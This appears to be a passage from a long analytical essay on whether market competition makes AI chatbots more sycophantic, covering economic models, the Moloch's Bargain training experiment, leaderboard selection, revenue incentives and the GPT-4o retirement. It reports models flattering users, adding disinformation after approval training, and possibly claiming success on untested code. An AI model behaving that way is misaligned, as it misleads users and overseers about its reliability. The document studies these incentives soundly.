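The evidence on Google is less direct. Its Gemini 3 model overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena shortly before the code red, which shows that visitors liked its answers but doesn't show how Google trained it. To judge Google or xAI as they can judge OpenAI, researchers would need to know which user signals enter the reward, how the companies choose among candidate models, and what their testers said before a launch. Still, a prominent leaderboard gives competing labs a reason to please the same visitors, even if their own customers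 want something else.

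## Whether competition makes models more sycophantic

Labs that compete for the same users may flatter them more, or they may have to be franker because users can leave for a rival. Economists and computer scientists have theories that predict each result. The theories differ mainly in what they assume about how much users can find out about an answer, and whether the labs all want the same thing from their users.

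### How a reputation for accuracy can lead to agreement

Cheng and Reshidi begin with the gap between what a company advertises and what a user asks about. If a company advertises that its chatbot excels at graduate-level mathematics, users learn little about how reliable it is on taxes or business. Each answer therefore gives the user both information and a clue to the chatbot's reliability on that topic. The company wants the chatbot to look as good on that topic as it does in the advertising, because people choose the assistant they believe is best.

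Suppose a user expects a new business to earn $100,000 in its first year and says so. The chatbot has evidence of its own that points to $50,000, but the evidence is noisy, so an honest estimate lies somewhere between the two:

estimate = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the evidence is more precise. If the company's advertising implies a β of 0.97, a chatbot that matched that advertising would answer $51,500. If the true β for business questions is only 0.3, the honest answer is $85,000.

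A reliable chatbot's answers therefore tend to be further from what users expected. A less reliable chatbot can imitate it by departing from users' expectations more than its evidence justifies, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If users never check answers, the company's best strategy is to multiply every departure from the user's expectation by √(0.97 / 0.3), or about 1.8, so the chatbot answers $73,000. Checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. The chatbot answers about $82,000 if users check a quarter of all answers at random, and about $84,000 if they check every one.

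The result changes if people check only the answers that surprise them. Checking hurts the less reliable chatbot even when it has been honest, because its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. The company behind it therefore gains by giving answers close to what people already believe, which they are unlikely to check.

Cheng and Reshidi work through a case with the same two values of β, in which the chance of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer toward 25% for a surprising one. The best policy moves about 85% of answers toward what the user expects. If the user's uncertainty about the earnings has a standard deviation of $50,000, the answer to the business question is among them, and the chatbot would answer with more than $85,000. It would still exaggerate when its evidence was very surprising, because the chance of a check stops rising at that point.

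How much a check reveals depends on the advertising. On average, checking an honest answer lowers the logarithm of the user's odds that the chatbot is as good as advertised by

D = ½ (q − 1 − ln q), where q = (1 − true β) / (1 − advertised β)

Suppose users check a share a of fully expected answers and nearly all surprising ones, with a steep rise in between. The company's best policy is then certain to be sycophantic for some answers if

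D × (1 − a) > ½ ln(advertised β / true β)

With the values above and a equal to zero, the left side is 9.6 and the right side is 0.59. If the company had advertised a β of only 0.5, the left side would be 0.03 and the right side 0.26, so the theorem would no longer guarantee any sycophancy.

This suggests one way competition could make flattery worse. Labs that try to outdo each other's benchmark scores raise what users expect of a chatbot on every topic, including those the benchmarks don't cover. Competition would instead eliminate this flattery if it made chatbots nearly as reliable on those topics as advertised. The flattery also fades where a chatbot knows next to nothing, because its honest answers would all be close to what the user expects and would reveal how little it knows. This flattery should therefore be most common on topics where a chatbot is moderately good.

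But the theory models only one company. Rivals appear only as the reason that company cares about its reputation, so the theory can't show whether flattery gets worse as more competitors enter. It also assumes that users know how the company has set its chatbot to report, though not how reliable the chatbot is, and that a check reveals the exact truth. Most importantly, it takes people's checking habits as given. If they check surprising answers only slightly more often than others, the chatbot may end up exaggerating.

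If the theory is right, removing rewards for agreement from training would leave this incentive in place, because the theory assumes no reward for agreement. Teaching users to check everything equally would lead models to exaggerate instead of flatter.

### Choosing between two answers

A user who sees two chatbots' answers side by side can also judge each answer by comparing it with the other. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a contest between two chatbots, each rewarded only for being chosen. One has the correct answer, the other has no information, and the user doesn't know which is which.

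In the basic version, the correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The user has a private estimate that is off by at most e, so any answer more than e away from it must be wrong. If only one of the two answers is within that range, the user picks it. If both are, they are equally likely to be right.

Tossing a coin in such cases would be a mistake. The uninformed chatbot would then give moderate answers, because these are plausible under more of the estimates the user might have. Hörner and Onuchic show that the user can prevent this by favoring the more extreme of two plausible answers. The uninformed chatbot then has no reason to play safe and guesses across the whole range, while the informed one does best by telling the truth. The user chooses wrongly with probability

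½ (e − e²/3)

That is about 5% when e is 0.1, 21% when it is 0.5 and 33% when it is 1. A longer debate between the chatbots could not improve on these odds.

When some correct answers are more common than others, or one chatbot starts with a better reputation, the uninformed chatbot may shift toward safer answers, which Hörner and Onuchic describe as a form of sycophancy. The informed chatbot still tells the truth, so on this account competition mainly makes uninformed chatbots sycophantic.

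The result assumes that the user cares only about finding the expert. Many people also enjoy agreement, and participants in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues tended to regard a flattering chatbot as objective. The result also requires users to favor the more surprising of two plausible answers, but raters in several preference datasets tended to favor the more agreeable one. The same contest has other equilibria, including one in which the user learns nothing from either chatbot's answer. Leading labs' chatbots also have similar knowledge, so users seldom have to choose between an expert and an uninformed chatbot.

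### Rivals with different biases

Competition can also help users when every company is biased, as long as the biases differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves this for a single user whose goals are close to a weighted average of the companies' goals. This condition becomes easier to meet as more companies with different goals enter the market.

Suppose two drug makers each sponsor a medical chatbot, and a patient has to take either drug A or drug B. The patient cares only about the health benefit, h. The maker of A values the outcome at h, plus 0.3 if the patient takes A, and the maker of B values it at h, plus 0.3 if the patient takes B. The average of the companies' two values is h + 0.15 whichever drug the patient takes. Better advice raises that average, so it must benefit at least one of the companies, which then has a reason to offer it and win the patient over. If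 both companies sold drug A, their biases wouldn't cancel and the argument would fail.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the argument to many users with different goals. They require two things of at least some of the companies:

- Each company's interests must be a sum of separate interests in what each user does, so that its stake in one person's choice doesn't depend on another's.
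- Each user's goals must be approximately a weighted sum of the companies' interests in that user, with no negative weights.

If companies can also personalize their chatbots, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned chatbot that had only the information all those companies share. The guarantee weakens as the conditions are met less exactly.

Without personalization, the same conditions can leave every user badly off. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two companies and two users who need the same information. In one version, each company values a correct choice by one user at ¼ and keeping the other user uninformed at ¾. A chatbot that must treat both users alike gives its company a value of at most ¼ if it informs them and ¾ if it tells them nothing. Both companies therefore withhold the information, and neither user can get it by switching. If the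 chatbots were personalized, they could inform one user without informing the other, and competition would then get the information to both.

The researchers used public opinion surveys to check how realistic the conditions are. Demographic groups represented users, and language models' answers to the same questions represented companies' goals. The groups' answers were fairly close to weighted combinations of the models' answers, and the fit improved as more models were added. Errors were about 40% larger for a stricter condition that can protect users even without personalization. The models weren't competing for users, so the test shows only that their answers were varied enough.

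Flattery is a hard case for both papers. If every company earns more when users come back, and flattery brings them back, the companies are all biased in the same direction, like two companies selling drug A. A subscription business and one that sells advertising might differ in how much flattery they want, but neither would have a reason to want a model that is too critical. The theory also assumes that users experiment and then pick the chatbot that serves them best. That is plausible for code, but someone who enjoys praise for a weak business plan may pick the wrong chatbot, and a personalized one could then tailor its praise to that person.

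A wider choice of models does not always help users either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which two platforms each choose one model to offer, and users go to the platform that suits them better. The users form two groups of equal size, A and B. The first model scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms pick different models, so group A gets 0.90 and group B gets 0.80, an average of 0.85.

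When a third model arrives, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. This would happen if the new model scored 0.92 with group A and 0.76 with group B. Either platform would earn less by going back to the model that group B prefers, because it would lose its share of group A. If group B were the users who like a chatbot to question them, both platforms could drop the franker model even though half of all users wanted it.

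### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

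For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who gave their thoughts on both versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's thoughts on both versions. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful content.

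The table shows the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Share before training | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
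| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six comparisons, although El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. In one post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist language, the measure closest to sycophancy, rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's.

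Some of these increases are tiny. Llama's rise in misrepresentation, which the paper's abstract gives as 14%, is about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o graded each set three times, and in two of those gradings the rate was the same before and after training. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more clearly, from about 17 posts to 49.

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in judging a pitch's appeal. But deception barely changed for this task and model, so most of the added appeal was probably ordinary salesmanship. El and Zou didn't test whether real readers also preferred the posts with invented facts.

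El and Zou acknowledge another weakness of simulated audiences, which is that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with demographic details such as age and income, the models won just as convincingly, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

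The experiment is better evidence about training on an audience's approval than about competition. During training, the model's opponent was another of its own drafts, and no rival company responded to what it did. A monopolist that trained on the same approval would get the same model. Competition matters here only if it makes companies more willing to train this way. Pressure from Google seems to have had that effect when Altman called for "better use of user signals".

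Companies can also refuse to allow some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because the company doesn't allow training on election content. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### A survey of 102 models

If competition were steadily making chatbots more sycophantic, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their user experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The 60 messages covered 30 decisions, with two messages leaning opposite ways on each. For example, the user leaned toward giving a stranger a substantial amount of money in one message and toward giving little or nothing in the other. An AI judge counted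 the points in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning.

Every model gave more supporting than opposing points on average. A few of the earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The share of supporting points changed by an estimated −0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.77). Separate ratings of agreement and flattery also show no significant trend. Giving three of the models more time to reason made little difference.

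The estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a slow change. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.4. A rise at the top of that range would have added nearly four points by September 2026. By comparison, the two chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment differed by 15 points over whole conversations, and users barely cared about the difference.

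The survey also leaves out much of what users experience. All the models received the same system prompt, which removes any differences due to companies' own instructions. The judge evaluated only the first reply, so a chatbot that holds firm once and then gives in would look frank. Most of the decisions were economic, and few resembled a quarrel with a partner. Each model counts equally, whether it has a thousand users or hundreds of millions. Rozado measured flattery after a user challenged the first answer and found that newer models tended to flatter more, so the trend may depend on the kind of sycophancy measured.

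Even a flat trend would have at least two explanations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement users like best, so going further would gain them nothing. Alternatively, users may want more agreement than developers choose to give them.

A simple formula shows why the trend alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose a company settles on a compromise between the level users like best, u, and the level its developers think right, d:

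level = (m × u + v × d) / (m + v)

The weights m and v measure how much the market and the developers' views count. If 60% of a chatbot's points support the user, that could be because users like 60% best and developers have no influence, or because users like 80% best, developers favor 40%, and the two count equally.

The explanations differ on what happens when competition grows. If m doubles, the level stays at 60% under the first explanation and rises to about 67% under the second. Competition among labs intensified between 2024 and 2026, so the flat trend slightly favors the idea of a satisfied market. But developers also worked harder against sycophancy in the same period, especially after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If v doubled along with m, the level would stay at 60% under the second explanation too.

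Other evidence is mixed. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't want more support than the baseline gave them, which suggests that demand for support in economic decisions is already met. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less, which suggests restraint, though it later made its models warmer. An average over 17 companies could also hide some labs reducing flattery while others increase it.

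A company could test whether user demand or developer restraint limits sycophancy by giving similar groups of users models that agree with them slightly more or slightly less than the current one for several months. If both changes lost users, the current model would already agree about as much as users want. If more agreement gained users and the company still didn't adopt it, developers would be keeping sycophancy below the level the market rewards.

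### Competing for votes on a leaderboard

AI developers also compete on public leaderboards for the approval of people who may never become customers. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, to convert the votes into a score for each model. A high rank brings a developer press coverage and helps it look like a leader.

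*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the site had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Some of the gain from this is luck, since the highest of 27 noisy scores will be too high even if all the versions are identical. If the versions differ, the company also selects for whatever visitors like. Under the assumptions of the earlier selection example, picking the best of 27 instead of the best of five would raise the expected increase in flattery from 0.35 to about 0.6 standard deviations per release.

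Meta then advertised a high arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version gave long answers full of emojis. The version Meta released for download ranked far lower when the site later tested it. The site's organizers said Meta should have made the difference clearer. In this case, competition for votes produced a more ingratiating model, but people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different one.

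Companies can also train on the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they increased the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They didn't measure whether the model also became more flattering. The researchers acknowledge that several of them had a stake in the findings because they work at Cohere, which submits models to the arena and had complained to the organizers about its treatment.

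The arena closely resembles the contest that Hörner and Onuchic describe, in which one judge compares two answers. Based on their theory, we would expect well-informed models to answer truthfully if visitors voted only to identify the better-informed model. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that arena visitors also tend to reward agreement with some false claims.

The organizers have tried to correct for style by adding it to the scoring formula:

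P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + g × (style of A − style of B))

Here r is a model's score, and g measures how much visitors favor a feature such as length or heavy formatting. Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, and three-quarters of A's lead in the formula comes from its longer answers. The corrected scores would predict that A wins about 53% of contests between answers of equal length. With this correction, making a model wordier would improve its rank much less.

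This correction removes only the effects of features the organizers measure. Length and formatting are easy to measure, but a short, plain answer can still tell a visitor that a bad idea is good. To correct for agreement, the organizers would need to know which answers agreed with the visitor and whether the visitor was right. Meanwhile, labs could switch from long answers to agreeable ones, since the corrected ranking would still reward agreement in full.

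## Which customers count, and whether products create their own demand

Leaderboard visitors pay nothing for the answers they judge, and paying customers don't all want the same thing. A software company wants code that runs, while someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening may mostly want it to be kind and remember what happened yesterday. Before a lab can train a model to meet market demand, it has to decide whose demand to follow. Some of that demand may also exist only because an earlier model behaved in a certain way.

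### What people use chatbots for

Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard published some of the most detailed usage figures in a 2025 working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They used software to sort about 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and the remaining 11% usually involved reflection, exploration or play. About 30% of use was for work. The leading topics were practical guidance (29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%), according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*.

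The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that only 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings and personal reflection. The Bunbury Herald's printing of the same article puts games and role play at 0.4%, including cases where users treated the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend". The conversations date from May 2024 to July 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. The two categories together made up just 2.3% of use, even though many people found that model unusually warm.

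OpenAI now publishes regular updates under the name Signals. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three topics were still the most common in mid-2026, and that making and analyzing images and other media had grown fastest, to 7.8% of messages.

Surveys that count people instead of messages find more personal use. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. About one in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support. A poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 27% of adult internet users in the United States had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. But that definition includes entertainment, which two-thirds of those users reported. Only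 20% of those users had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure for companionship.

The two kinds of figure are compatible, because many people can have a regular habit that accounts for only a small share of messages. In mid-2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 2.3% of those messages were personal talk or role play, and one user in ten sent all of them, each of those users would have sent about six a week.

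The measured share may also be too low. The February report on Signals by OpenAI (2026) says the data leave out users who give an age under 18 or have opted out of training. Sorting by topic can miss companionship, since someone may ask for help with a novel partly because they enjoy the company. ChatGPT's figures also can't include people who use a separate companion app. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding product Codex, so personal talk must be a smaller share of everything OpenAI's models do.

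OpenAI has an interest in showing that people use ChatGPT productively, but it partly credits the Signals data to Tom Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig, who both left the company as critics.

### What each source of income rewards

A use's share of messages is a poor guide to its share of revenue. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Yet coding tools helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in revenue. Each source of income gives a lab a reason to train different behaviors.

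| Source of income | What brings in more money | Behavior it tends to reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer subscriptions | Customers who renew | Useful answers, a likeable manner, memory of past chats |
| Business accounts | Managers who buy access for their staff | Accuracy, predictability, few embarrassing answers |
| Coding tools | More work that developers hand over | Code that passes tests, long tasks without supervision |
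| Advertising | More messages, and more talk about things to buy | Longer conversations, a pleasant tone, interest in shopping |
| Companion apps | Users who stay in a relationship with the character | Affection, constant availability, a stable personality |

Subscriptions and advertising differ in what an extra message is worth:

monthly profit from a subscriber = price − cost per message × messages

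monthly profit from an ad-supported user = (ad income per message − cost per message) × messages

As an invented example, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, each message costs the company one cent to answer, and each message from an ad-supported user brings in 1.5 cents. If a chatbot got users to send 1,000 messages a month instead of 500, the monthly profit from a subscriber would fall from $15 to $10, while the profit from an ad-supported user would double from $2.50 to $5.

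A subscription therefore seems to give users some protection from a chatbot that keeps them talking, but a small rise in renewals would remove it. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays ten months and, at $15 a month, brings in $150. If longer conversations cut that to $10 a month, the average subscriber would have to stay 15 months to bring in as much, which requires a renewal rate of just over 93%. Longer conversations would therefore bring in more money if they raised the renewal rate by more than about three percentage points.

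Employers usually buy business accounts for their employees to use. An employee may enjoy praise for a weak business plan, but the employer loses money if the company follows the plan. This should make business products franker, unless managers judge a chatbot by how much their staff like using it. Code is easier to check than advice, but a model could still please its buyers by reporting success on work that nobody tests.

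Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship with the AI. Chai, another such app, chose its replies partly by predicting how many more messages a user would send. General-purpose chatbots seem to serve far more of the market for AI companionship, at least among American adults. Of the people in the Elon poll who used AI for personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The poll included only people who used language models such as ChatGPT, so it may have missed some who used only a companion app. Still, OpenAI has many companion users even though it doesn't sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion.

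A lab that serves several groups with one model has to weigh their preferences against each other. Suppose a chatbot has 900 casual users, who pay an average of $1 a month and like it best when 70% of its points support them. It also has 100 business users, who pay $30 and prefer 50%. The average preference is 68% if the lab counts each user equally, and 55% if it counts each dollar equally. Both are measures of market demand, and a manager chooses between them by picking daily users or revenue as the main measure. Separate products or settings would avoid the compromise, but only for people who use them.

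### OpenAI's turn toward business

In 2026, OpenAI changed which customers it put first. Anthropic had built its business on coding tools, and its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion within months, according to *High-wire act*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. OpenAI's was $24 billion at the time, although more than 900 million people regularly used ChatGPT. By August, the figures were about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek, which cites TIME.

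OpenAI dropped projects that its leaders considered "side quests", including the video generator Sora, and moved resources to Codex. "We really have to nail productivity," Fidji Simo told employees. Some of the abandoned projects had come from Sam Altman more than from customers. In a private chat jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", staff worked out how to build products he had already announced online. In July 2026, OpenAI's revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers for the first time.

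This change of customers is an imperfect test of demand's influence because OpenAI's staff changed too. In the same period, OpenAI merged the Codex and ChatGPT product teams and lost several senior executives, including Simo. Businesses may also have come because the models were already good at coding, which researchers had their own reasons to improve. The episode is better evidence of how a lab picks its market. OpenAI already had far more users than Anthropic's revenue suggested it needed, but it still pursued a different kind of buyer for the revenue.

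OpenAI still sought to earn money from consumers. After Altman's "code red" postponed work on advertising, the company introduced ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). That spring, it was building more advertising products while cutting other consumer projects. Users who see ads and businesses that buy Codex now give OpenAI reasons to train for different behavior.

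### The erotic chatbot that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025, Altman announced a plan to allow erotic conversations in December, which OpenAI then moved to early 2026. In March 2026, the company put the plan on hold indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

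Each group involved seems to have had a different objection. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees doubted the product fit OpenAI's mission. Outside advisers feared unhealthy attachments. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

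The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, concern about expected revenue stopped a behavior that some users wanted. That is still market demand, but from a wider set of customers and backers. The employees' objections would count as researcher push, and the filtering problem as a limit of training methods. All three weighed against the behavior, so the case can't show which mattered most. It does show that demand from some users isn't enough when serving them could put off better-paying customers.

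### GPT-4o from its users' side

The clearest public demand for a particular chatbot personality came from people who were about to lose one. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch event. Within hours, users posted petitions and farewells under #keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

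*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from that first week or so. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user called it a partner in a creative business. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent a vocal group rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

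Altman answered on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Users who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. Some OpenAI staff were openly hostile to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes a November post by a member of the company's technical staff: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

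OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service with about 800 million weekly users, so the number may have been several times higher.

The percentage also counts people who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose between models. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. That's still a small minority, and keeping an old model running costs money. OpenAI's decision is consistent with both commercial sense and its developers' dislike of the model. We can learn little from it about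 which motive prevailed, because the company gave up so few customers.

Protest peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Hardly any posts were mainly about what to switch to. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer interface, where versions of the model remained available.

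OpenAI drew on feedback from these users for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let people choose a base style for ChatGPT, such as Friendly, and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm separately. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the warmer models, on March 11, 2026, four months after its launch, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users can keep a setting when the model changes, but it may not produce the same personality in the new model.

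### Created or revealed

One reading of this history is that GPT-4o created users' attachment to it. ChatGPT's users didn't pick the model for its personality, since it was the default for 451 days. ChatGPT's mobile revenue jumped 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model, before most buyers could have grown fond of it. They were probably responding to its advertised abilities. Users grew attached later, as they used the model. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that cited personal support or a shared history also cited trust or a relationship.

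The best evidence for this reading is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking chatbots made people modestly more inclined to seek AI companionship. Supply can therefore raise demand. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of that growth could come from better models, and some from people learning what a chatbot can do, which needn't involve attachment.

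GPT-4o may instead have revealed an existing want. People had sought out companion apps before GPT-4o existed, and when Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, many of its users grieved much as GPT-4o's users did two years later. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, which suggests they wanted a certain kind of relationship more than a particular product.

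GPT-4o also affected some people much more than others. Hundreds of millions used it, but Verasight's November 2025 survey, *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, found that only 6% of Americans said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with any chatbot. If the model's behavior were enough to create attachment, more of its users should have become attached. It probably met a need that only some people had. One respondent to the Elon poll, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social needs.

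The earlier apps don't show whether demand came before the product, because Replika's users had also spent months with a chatbot that behaved affectionately. A need for company also isn't yet market demand, since hardly anyone could have said what they would pay for a warm chatbot before one existed. It seems most likely that people already wanted company, and that using the product made them want it from that particular chatbot. A lonely person who wanted someone to talk to in 2023 might by 2025 want GPT-4o specifically.

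Part of the protest was about losing a choice, which had little to do with either reading. People often resist when someone takes away a choice, even one they hadn't valued much. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. The posts that mentioned a loss of choice weren't clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. OpenAI might have faced some of the same anger if it had removed a cold but familiar model.

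A product can create the demand that shapes its successor. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer partly because users missed GPT-4o, which looks like demand-pull, but those users had learned to want GPT-4o's manner from a model OpenAI had already trained and released. As in Walsh's account of the chemical industry, demand can explain the later product without explaining the first.

### What defaults and menus could show

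A lab could separate the two readings by randomly giving new users either a warm or a neutral chatbot, then, after three months, showing everyone the same menu of personalities with nothing preselected. Suppose 30% of those who started with the warm chatbot picked a warm personality, but only 10% of those who started with the neutral one did. Roughly 10 percentage points of the warm group's 30 would reflect demand that didn't depend on the default, and the other 20 would come from having used the warm chatbot. If 30% of both groups picked a warm personality, the default would have created none of that demand.

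Some of the 20 points could be habit. To check, the lab could move everyone to the neutral version for a month or two and then offer the menu again. If the difference disappeared, that would suggest people had been used to the warm version and that it had not lastingly changed what they wanted.

An ordinary settings menu is less informative, because the people who open it aren't typical. In the Elon poll, 28% of those who used AI for personal purposes had given it instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customized its personality. Depending on how much those groups overlap, 56% to 72% had done neither. The poll doesn't record whether people asked for more warmth or more frankness. Some would want more frankness, since 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking.

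Figures on particular personalities are even rarer. Few of ChatGPT's responses came from its Nerdy personality, which is consistent with most people staying with the default. If they do, developers strongly influence what users get used to, and the ratings and return visits that a lab later treats as demand come mostly from people reacting to a personality they didn't choose.

OpenAI could get some evidence from its existing records without running a trial. People who joined ChatGPT after February 13, 2026 have never had GPT-4o there, while many longtime subscribers used it for more than a year. OpenAI could compare how often the two groups choose Friendly and turn up the warmth, matching people by age and by what they use ChatGPT for. Similar rates would suggest that people want warmth whether or not they have used GPT-4o. If longtime subscribers choose warmth much more often, using GPT-4o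 may have led them to want it.

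## What the market rewards in safety, and what it leaves out

People who want a warmer chatbot can pick one from a menu, and the company can count how many do. Safety is harder to sell this way. Customers may pay for protection from harms they would notice, but safety also covers harms they would never notice and harms to people who aren't customers. If market demand sets behavioral targets, labs will train mainly for the safety that customers pay for, and the rest will depend on developers and the law.

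### Who is harmed, and who can tell

Buyers have more reason to pay for a safety property when the harm it prevents would fall on them and they could see it.

| Safety property | Example of what happens without it | Who is harmed | Whether the buyer notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | A coding agent deletes a company's database | The buyer | At once |
| Obedience to instructions | An agent told to draft an email also sends it | The buyer | Soon |
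| Data protection | An AI provider keeps a law firm's confidential files | The buyer and its clients | Perhaps only after a leak, though its lawyers can read the contract |
| Protection from flattery | Someone invests their savings in a weak business plan that the chatbot praised | The user | Years later, if ever |
| Protection of other people | A chatbot writes a convincing scam email | A stranger | Yes, but it costs the buyer nothing |
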